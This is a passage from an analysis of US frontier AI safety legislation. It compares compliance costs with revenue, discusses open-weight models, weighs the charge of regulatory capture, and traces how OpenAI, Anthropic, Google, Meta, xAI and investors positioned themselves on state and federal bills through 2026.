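| Developer's yearly revenue | Compliance bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% |
| $65 billion | 0.03% |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's position in August 2026, when its revenue was running at $65 billion a year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Relative to its revenue, a company with $1 billion carries ten times the burden of a company with $10 billion. This is the scale advantage critics have in mind.

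A revenue threshold limits the advantage. In the three states, compliance costs of $20 million would take at most 4 percent of the revenue of any developer that owes the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, because its middle tier begins at revenue of $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, which is less than the compliance costs. But a company with so little revenue relies on investors' money, so its AI spending is a better measure. To fall in the middle tier, it must spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and $20 million is 6 percent of that. For a company that only just reaches the top tier, $20 million is 0.6 percent of AI spending.

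Published estimates of the paperwork cost are far below $20 million. Rinehart's highest estimate for the original New York bill was 2,810 hours in the first year. Even at $395 an hour, the highest contractor's rate he cites in his work on AI compliance costs, this comes to $1.1 million. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from frontier developers in 2024, it expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year. According to AEI, the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called that estimate far too low, and one executive guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Official estimates of this kind are often too high or too low. A cost of $20 million is plausible only if it includes testing, security and outside assessors, and some developers already pay for much of that.

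Training costs far more than compliance. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that training programmes for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects a cost of one to three billion per model by late 2027. A $20 million compliance bill is 4 percent of a $500 million programme and 1 percent of a $2 billion one. Few investors who could fund such a programme would abandon it because of that bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs, and on these figures computing is a much higher barrier than compliance.

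Delay could cost more than either the paperwork or the testing. A company earning $65 billion a year takes in about $5.4 billion a month. If waiting a month for permission to release a new model cost it a tenth of that, it would lose about $540 million, as much as 27 years of the compliance bill. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes a regulator for AI, which he calls a "DMV for AI", partly because he expects models to wait in long queues for testing and approval. A queue would cost the leaders the most money, but it might do more damage to a newcomer, because a leader can keep selling its current model while it waits and a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

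### Exempt firms and firms about to cross a threshold

Small developers pay nothing directly under frontier AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build on models that others developed. Amodei argued in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The thresholds support his claim as far as direct costs go, because rules that bind only the largest firms raise costs for those firms and not for exempt ones.

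The rules may cover some companies that modify other developers' models. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts both the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a small company that downloaded a model above 10^26 operations and adjusted it might become a frontier developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses counting a company that fine-tunes a model only if it uses more than 15 percent of the original computing. For a model at 10^26 operations, that much computing would have cost over $15 million in early 2025, more than most small firms could spend.

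Firms about to cross a threshold are worse placed. A developer whose annual revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million becomes subject to all of the heavier state duties. Few fast-growing companies would hold back sales to avoid them, but they do have to prepare. Under California's test, a developer has until the new year, because only the previous calendar year's revenue counts. The FRONTIER Act's test would apply on the first day of every month and cover the preceding 36 months. After the act's first year, a developer that qualified as large for the first time would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor, disclose its owners and pay a fee. Without a current filing, it could not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The fees would have to cover the cost of running the register, but the bill does not say how to divide them. An equal split would fall hardest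 on the smallest registrant.

These companies best fit the theory that incumbents use rules to keep out newcomers, since they are too small to lobby heavily and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote their frameworks years ago. But the cost of complying is small relative to their spending, which weakens the theory. A company that has just spent $1 billion on AI can hire auditors and lawyers within 90 days.

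### Large developers that spend little on safety

A rule can also cost some leading companies more than others. Suppose one developer already spends $200 million a year on testing and security and a competitor of the same size spends $50 million. A law that requires the higher level of spending would add nothing to the first developer's costs and $150 million a year to the second's.

xAI is the likeliest real example, given the brief safety framework that Bullock criticized. SB 53 costs it little, because the law lets a company decide how much its framework promises. The FRONTIER Act would cost it more. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a licensed assessor would judge whether a top-tier developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor would report at least every six months and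 recommend corrections. A thin document would not survive that for long, and the penalties run to $1 million per violation per day.

The careful developers would probably profit less than the $150 million suggests. Safety work is mostly a fixed cost, so it does not raise the price at which xAI can sell. Its rivals would gain if xAI released models later, spent less on computing or gave up, but a company with Elon Musk's resources is unlikely to give up over such a sum.

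But careful developers would also gain from a rule, because without one they pay for safety while competing against companies that don't. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, defended it on this ground, writing in a passage Rinehart quotes that it would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". Such a rule raises rivals' costs, but only to the level that the careful firm already pays. Raising careless firms' costs in this way is also the purpose of a safety law, as Liebeler's argument about such firms implies.

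### What an open-weight developer cannot do

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can do everything a closed developer does before release, but the two have very different powers afterwards.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and test before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Protect weights from theft | For as long as the model is in use | Until release |
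| Report serious incidents | Can watch how customers use the model | Learns of misuse only if somebody reports it |
| Update safeguards after release | Changes the version on its own servers | Can publish a safer version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdraw the model | Cuts off access | Can stop hosting it, but others' copies keep running |

The clearest difference between closed and open-weight developers is the ability to withdraw a model after release. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic could comply because customers reach the model through servers it controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn copies already abroad.

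The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban an abusive customer or retrain the model if it turns out to help with cyberattacks. Anyone who has a model's weights can skip the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. A sound test of an open-weight model therefore has to cover what the model can do after users remove its protections, which makes the test more expensive and harder to pass.

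California's legislators saw the difficulty early. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, the 2025 draft asked developers to describe emergency shutdown procedures only as far as they controlled the model, and did not penalize them for failing to report incidents they could not have known about. The final law has no shutdown requirement, and its security duty covers only unreleased weights. In New York, Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allowed developers to explain in an incident report what they could not know about a model someone else had modified. An open-weight developer can comply with these laws at about the same cost as a closed one.

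The federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a company that had sold access to a model for months might owe a new transparency report before publishing the weights. That is reasonable, since releasing the weights changes the risk and the report costs little. The emergency power is harder to apply to open-weight models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could stop offering the model and cancel the next release, but could not recall existing copies. Nor could the developer add a new safeguard to those copies if an assessor recommended one, so the assessor might conclude that the only adequate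 precaution was never to publish the weights.

The possible remedies in Anthropic's framework include, in extreme cases, requiring a developer to restrict access to models already in use. No open-weight developer could obey such an order. If lawmakers required developers to show before release that they could obey it, the rule would in effect ban open weights for the most capable models, while closed developers could comply at almost no cost. In the theory of raising rivals' costs, a standard is most profitable when it excludes competitors and costs its sponsor nothing.

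Two drafting choices would largely determine which developers bear the cost. Lawmakers could limit duties after release to what a developer controls, as the California draft did, and they could rely on pre-release tests that set the same risk limit for open-weight and closed models. Some open-weight models would still fail, though better methods might help more of them pass. In his 27 July 2026 post *A position on open-weights models*, Amodei pointed to research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which may make such models safer before release.

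### The charge of regulatory capture

The argument over open weights became a public fight in July 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40 percent lower cost, and that Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Any cloud company can host a model once its weights are published, which puts direct pressure on the prices of closed models.

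OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observed that closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. While he worked at the White House, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. After Kimi K3 appeared, he warned against "bureaucratic controls" that he blamed on hysteria, fear and companies seeking capture. In August he said Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet.

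OpenAI replied that it saw open models as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but did not explain how that framework would treat them. A spokesperson added that China's progress was no argument against openness. OpenAI had already released an open model, and it later joined 235 companies in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories told Washington that open weights strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace (Microsoft, 2026). Several signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers.

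Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine or other defence takes years. He asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for tighter controls on chip exports and on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

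Researchers worried about losing access to Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that this would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open-weight models far more freely than closed ones. Advocates of open models also feared that treating distillation as theft could restrict models that were not distilled from others. For example, the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling American models, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) found no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had been distilled from Anthropic's Mythos.

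The charge of regulatory capture is weak against frontier safety laws in general, because they exempt small firms and the published cost estimates are tiny beside the cost of training. It is more convincing for open weights, where a badly drafted duty could remove a whole class of competitors. Even there, the evidence about motive is mixed. Amodei opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, noting that it would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. Self-interest and a real concern about misuse can also lead to the same proposal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but suggests that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

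Amodei's call to test all capable models also goes beyond the framework his company published a month earlier, which covers only developers above a revenue or spending threshold. That framework would not cover a startup with a dangerous open-weight model and modest finances, or a Chinese company of the same size.

### Chinese developers and their American customers

American safety laws are hard to enforce against companies based in China. New York's law covers foreign developers that make their models available in the state, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a firm with no American office or assets. Companies that host the firm's model in the United States have no duties under the law because they are not frontier developers. Some Chinese firms are too large to be exempt because of their size. Alibaba, which makes the open-weight Qwen models, aims to raise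 its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion, which implies that it already earns about $20 billion.

If American developers obey a rule and Chinese ones ignore it, only the American firms' costs rise. American companies that publish their model weights lose the most, because they compete with Chinese models for the same customers. Sacks similarly warns that a regulator would handicap the United States against China. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, so they do not even out the cost of frontier safety duties.

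This gives American developers a reason to want the same tests for foreign models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet American standards, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for American models. Amodei conceded that testing would work only if it were global and included China's government.

Restrictions could instead fall on customers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing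 the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The first recommendation would impose costs on firms that no frontier safety law covers, including startups that built products on Chinese weights. These firms would have to switch to American suppliers. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, many would have to use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, at least until American open models caught up.

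## What AI developers have asked for

A frontier developer may want a single national safety law for at least four reasons, and its response to state bills and federal floors would depend on which reasons it has.

| Motive | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | Strict state bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Accepts any single rule, and likes a lax one best | Sees little benefit, because states can still differ | Objects if it departs from other states' laws |
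| Raising rivals' costs | Wants strict terms that rivals find harder to meet | Supports it on the same condition | Supports it on the same condition |
| Defensive preemption | Wants one when strict state laws look likely | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Safety | Accepts one only if it protects people better than the states would | Supports it | Supports it |

Some of these motives are hard to tell apart. Companies that want simplicity and companies that fear state legislation both ask for a federal standard that states cannot exceed. But a company that wants simplicity should be content if the states copy one another, while one that fears state legislation should lose interest in federal law when state legislatures are inactive. Companies that care about safety and companies that want to raise their rivals' costs should both support strict rules, but only the first should still support a rule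 that would cost them a lot or spare their competitors.

Public requests are also imperfect evidence of motive. A company may endorse a bill it expects to fail, or ask for less than it wants because it thinks nothing stronger can pass.

### OpenAI

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. No state was then close to regulating frontier developers, so a wish to head off state rules can't explain the request. Concern for safety could explain it, and so could a wish to raise rivals' costs, since OpenAI was well ahead of most competitors. But two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

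Once states began to act, OpenAI opposed the strictest bill and asked for federal law instead. In August 2024 it wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them, keep the ability to shut them down, and answer to the attorney general for catastrophes. OpenAI argued that such risks were a federal matter. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies voluntarily cooperate with federal testers in return for relief from state AI laws. This would have been close to null preemption, which blocks state laws without putting federal rules in their place. A company motivated mainly by safety or by a wish to burden its rivals would have had little reason to propose it.

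In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to count a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request is harder to interpret because the two options differed in strictness. The European code is stricter than SB 53, and OpenAI had already signed it, so that option would only have saved duplicated work. A federal agreement was voluntary and could have been much weaker than the state law.

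On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, which Khan (2026) reproduces provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI asked Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and then to preempt state laws that address the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI calls this reverse federalism, because the states develop the rules and Congress adopts them.

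Under the blueprint, developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and secure unreleased model weights, and large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI also asked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, which none of the three states requires.

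CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also concedes that the design has a legitimate purpose, which is to avoid putting one government censor between a company and its customers.

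The blueprint includes requirements that place a small burden on a leading developer, such as audits and reports, but leaves out a government power to delay a release, which could be the largest burden.

Khan worries most about timing. Congress could preempt state laws on the day it passed the statute, but there are no agreed tests for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and few auditors are qualified to do the work. Definitions can also take years. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. California's law, already in force, could therefore lapse long before its federal replacement worked.

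Six weeks after the blueprint, Lehane (2026) explained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* what OpenAI wanted from the states in the meantime. They could create a de facto national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. Those laws should require only incident reporting, independent audits, and a published framework with risk assessments. Lehane argued that anything more risked "policy creep" and that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

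OpenAI's support for matching state laws, including its endorsement of the Illinois audits, fits the simplicity motive well. But its advice that states stop there also fits defensive preemption, because state laws that never grow stricter remove most of the threat. Since March 2025, OpenAI has moved from favoring a voluntary arrangement to supporting compulsory audits and testing, as the defensive model predicts when strict state laws become more likely.

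The models had also become more dangerous, which gives OpenAI a safety reason for the same change. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its policy proposals, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing that AI companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. These limits could delay OpenAI's own products, a risk the June blueprint did not pose.

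### Anthropic before the leaked bill

Dario Amodei described Anthropic's strategy in a long post on X in December 2026, replying to a critic in the AI safety movement. A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), includes a full translation of the post.

Amodei wrote that in 2024 Anthropic reached two conclusions about SB 1047. The first was that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and the second was that the large companies disliked it far more than ordinary legislation. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, did not count as large. Amodei spent several weeks on the bill, drafting alternative structures and writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. The amendments would have dropped a planned state agency and stopped the state from suing a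 developer over poor safety practices before a catastrophe occurred.

The other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September 2024. Amodei also reported pressure on Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, including a threat from an investor that he compared to the Mafia's.

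In June 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an op-ed opposing the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the broadest preemption on offer, and calling for a national transparency standard. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that ten years was too long given the pace of technical progress and that the moratorium could leave nobody overseeing AI. A company that wanted only simplicity or protection from state rules would have supported the moratorium.

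Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and later supported the New York and Illinois laws. Some safety advocates thought SB 53 was weak. Amodei replied that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that the bill's author had to compromise until a second large AI company was at least neutral. If so, the content of SB 53 depended on what the least reluctant of the other large developers would accept. This fits CSIS's observation that the state bills that passed were the ones that mirrored companies' existing practices.

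By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than transparency. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks was unclear, so detailed rules could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe one.

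In the framework it published with the essay, Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures. Even then, preemption should cover only the specific functions Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Under the framework, courts should resolve ambiguity in favour of the states, and complying with federal law would not give a developer immunity from state lawsuits.

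A weakness of the condition is that it compares the federal law with Anthropic's proposal rather than with the strictest state law. The proposal gives developers 15 days to report incidents, while New York and Illinois will require most reports within 72 hours. Congress could therefore meet Anthropic's condition and still lengthen the deadline in both states.

On most other points the framework would require more than the states do. Developers would publish a full risk report every six months, and independent evaluators would publish their own reviews of it. Agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Penalties would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would be heaviest for the largest developers, including Anthropic.

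Anthropic's requests up to June 2026 fit the safety motive best. They also partly fit the motive of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic already publishes much of what it wants others to publish. Amodei wrote that he had studied public choice economics to test the charge of regulatory capture, and concluded that critics' application of the idea to AI made almost no sense. His conclusion is weak evidence because he runs Anthropic. The low cost of complying with these laws compared with training, and their exemptions for smaller firms, are stronger evidence against regulatory capture.

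### The export-control order of June 2026

Federal officials gave developers something else to fear in June. An executive order early that month called for a voluntary arrangement letting the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

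An order like this can cost a developer far more than a safety law. By August, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, or about $3.4 billion over the 19 days between the withdrawal and the return of the models. Losing a tenth of that would have cost the company about $340 million, equal to 17 years of the illustrative $20 million compliance bill used earlier. The true loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic's revenue was probably lower in June and customers could still use its other models.

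Preempting state law does not prevent such an order. To guard against one, a company needs a statute that limits federal officials, for example by fixing the tests and deadlines in advance or by requiring a court's approval before the government can withdraw a model. A company with this aim may accept demanding duties as long as it knows what they are. The aim does not directly determine whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling, so a company can combine it with any of the four motives in the table.

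In July, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that the government was testing models before the federal process was complete. He asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" and objected to both an undefined federal process and a patchwork of state laws.

Anthropic had wanted limits on federal discretion before the order. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department acted, and it already listed several possible safeguards against misuse of an agency's power:

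- The agency would have to sue in order to impose a remedy, with faster or provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent.
- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment.
- The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through quick judicial review.

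Anthropic presented these as options that lawmakers could combine, and suggested starting with a lighter version. Four months later, one of the options was the core of a draft bill.

### The draft bill leaked in October 2026

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to meet the same thresholds as in California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

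The draft also required developers to undergo independent evaluation. The evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft differed from Anthropic's June framework on several points, and Amodei later moved in the other direction on most of them.

| | June framework | October draft bill | Amodei, November and December |
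|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Preempt only for a federal regime as strong as the framework, and narrowly | Preempt rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law mainly a floor |
| Power to block | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | Federal court order sought by Commerce | Power to delay or stop unsafe releases, through a formal process such as the courts |
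| Evaluators | Standards, possible licensing, measures against shopping | Self-certified, with no licensing | Embedded in the company with access like an employee's |
| Liability | No immunity for complying | State common law remains | No weakening of tort law |

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which is stricter on evaluators and on blocking models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the court would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete to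 be the cheapest and least demanding, a problem he also sees in Illinois's audits.

Hashim also described the draft as rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He credited the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

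This draft was too weak to meet the standard Anthropic set in June for preempting state laws. It dropped the measures against evaluator shopping, and its power to block models was narrower than the framework allowed. Hashim attributed this to Anthropic protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, likewise thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could restrain everyone.

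The terms support that reading, but they also suggest a second motive. The ban on suspensions by other agencies, and the court's freedom to ignore Commerce's judgment, address the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. But the draft also barred state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, even though states had played no part in the June order. That provision looks like defensive preemption, and by October the threat was real, because Hashim reported that stronger state laws were imminent.

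### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what it would look like as a bill. It left out newer ideas that the company had not yet worked out how to turn into policy.

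Cimino wrote that preemption should be traded for a national policy that is "generally stronger and broader" than the states could achieve. He compared it to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino's political reason for including preemption was that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that did not constrain regulation.

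Cimino wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act quickly on workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those risks are ordinary, while some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that the workplace safety law lets the Labor Secretary obtain an emergency order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards, and thought it had already done this with Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

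Cimino's reply is also a reason not to treat the draft as a full response to the June order. He wrote that the blocking procedure did not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. If the final text had preserved those controls, Commerce could have issued the same order again.

In his December post, Amodei wrote that he had told staff to go ahead with the draft to show that Anthropic took its framework seriously, and that he thought a federal bill might, for the first time, be better than pure preemption. He took responsibility for two mistakes. Staff had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He had not read the draft because he did not consider it a major push for legislation, whereas he had read all of SB 1047 repeatedly.

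His explanation is believable, and it makes the draft weaker evidence about his intentions. But it explains less about the company's intentions. People at Anthropic wrote a preemption clause broader than the company's published position and circulated it to congressional offices working on AI safety, and the public learned of it only because Politico published the text.

Amodei also defended the court requirement by arguing that an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous, while one with arbitrary power over releases never has to follow a disciplined process and so may approve too much. Evidence from other industries is mixed. After the EPA lost the asbestos case in 1991, it restricted almost nothing. The courts did make the Energy Department stricter on appliances, but only because an environmental group had sued it for doing too little. Because only Commerce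 can start a case under the court requirement, the requirement does not help when the department prefers not to act.

By the time he wrote the post, Amodei had already changed his position on preemption in public. His essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Independent parties test models and audit companies.
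3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the development of frontier AI.

He added that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also said that complying with the bill should not protect a company from liability.

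Support for a federal floor best distinguishes a safety motive from defensive preemption, since a company that fears state rules gains nothing from a floor. Anthropic's position since November therefore fits a safety motive better than the October draft did. The position was also easier to take by then. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January, so a broad federal ceiling had become less likely to pass. The words "primarily" and "most" also leave room for some preemption, and how much won't be clear until there is a bill.

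### The Massachusetts bills

Massachusetts comes closest to a controlled comparison. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a frontier safety bill there. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, and both faced the same pending federal bills and the same three enacted state laws. Anything that affected both equally, such as the number of states with their own rules or the chance that Congress would act, can't explain why they disagreed.

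OpenAI generally took Lehane's position that summer, that states should keep to the core elements of the existing laws without adding to them. Amodei lists Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana as states where Anthropic worked for bills stronger than SB 53.

Simplicity cannot explain Anthropic's choice, because a version stronger than the existing laws makes the rules less uniform. Defensive preemption can't easily explain it either, because a defensive company wants to avoid strict state laws. The remaining explanations are safety and raising rivals' costs. The stronger version would have burdened OpenAI more if Anthropic already did most of what it required and OpenAI did not.

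Anthropic may also have had a strategic reason. The more likely strict state laws become, the stricter the federal law that other developers will accept to replace them. A company that wants a demanding federal law can therefore gain by supporting demanding state bills, even if it expects Congress to preempt them later. Amodei similarly described SB 53 as a beginning that made later, stronger bills possible.

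The comparison covers only two companies and one state, and a company gives up little by endorsing a bill. OpenAI may also sincerely believe that matching laws are the quickest way to a good national standard. Still, the disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier developers share one interest and want the same law.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the investors

Google has mostly asked for uniform rules. It opposed SB 1047, and in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan it supported federal preemption of state rules on frontier development. It also signed the European code of practice. Defensive preemption and a desire for simplicity would explain these positions about equally well.

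In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that a new federal agency license the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. As with Altman's request that month, no pending state law could have prompted Microsoft's proposal. Microsoft sells cloud computing to AI developers, so licensing data centres could have favoured it over smaller cloud companies, but the proposal also matched widespread worry about AI that spring.

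Meta has resisted strict rules more consistently than the other large developers. It opposed SB 1047, partly because the bill would have made developers of open-weight models responsible for what others did with them, and it declined to sign the European code. But it called SB 53, a much lighter bill, a positive step. The two California bills differed greatly for a company with open-weight models, so cost is enough to explain Meta's change of position.

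xAI's record is the least consistent. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Safety would explain that, and Musk had warned about AI risk for years, but so would raising rivals' costs, since xAI was then a newcomer trying to catch up. A law that slowed the leaders as much as xAI would have done it no harm. Since then xAI has signed only the safety chapter of the European code, published a thin framework under SB 53 and sued to stop Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

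Venture capital investors have opposed the state laws most strongly. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, campaigned against SB 1047 and supported the 2025 moratorium. In December 2025 it asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models, while still letting states punish harmful uses. Most of its startups fall below the thresholds in frontier safety laws, so direct compliance costs explain little of its opposition. The firm may worry that the thresholds will fall or that its startups will grow into them. It also invests in companies that build on open-weight models, which a strict rule could make scarce.

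### Political spending

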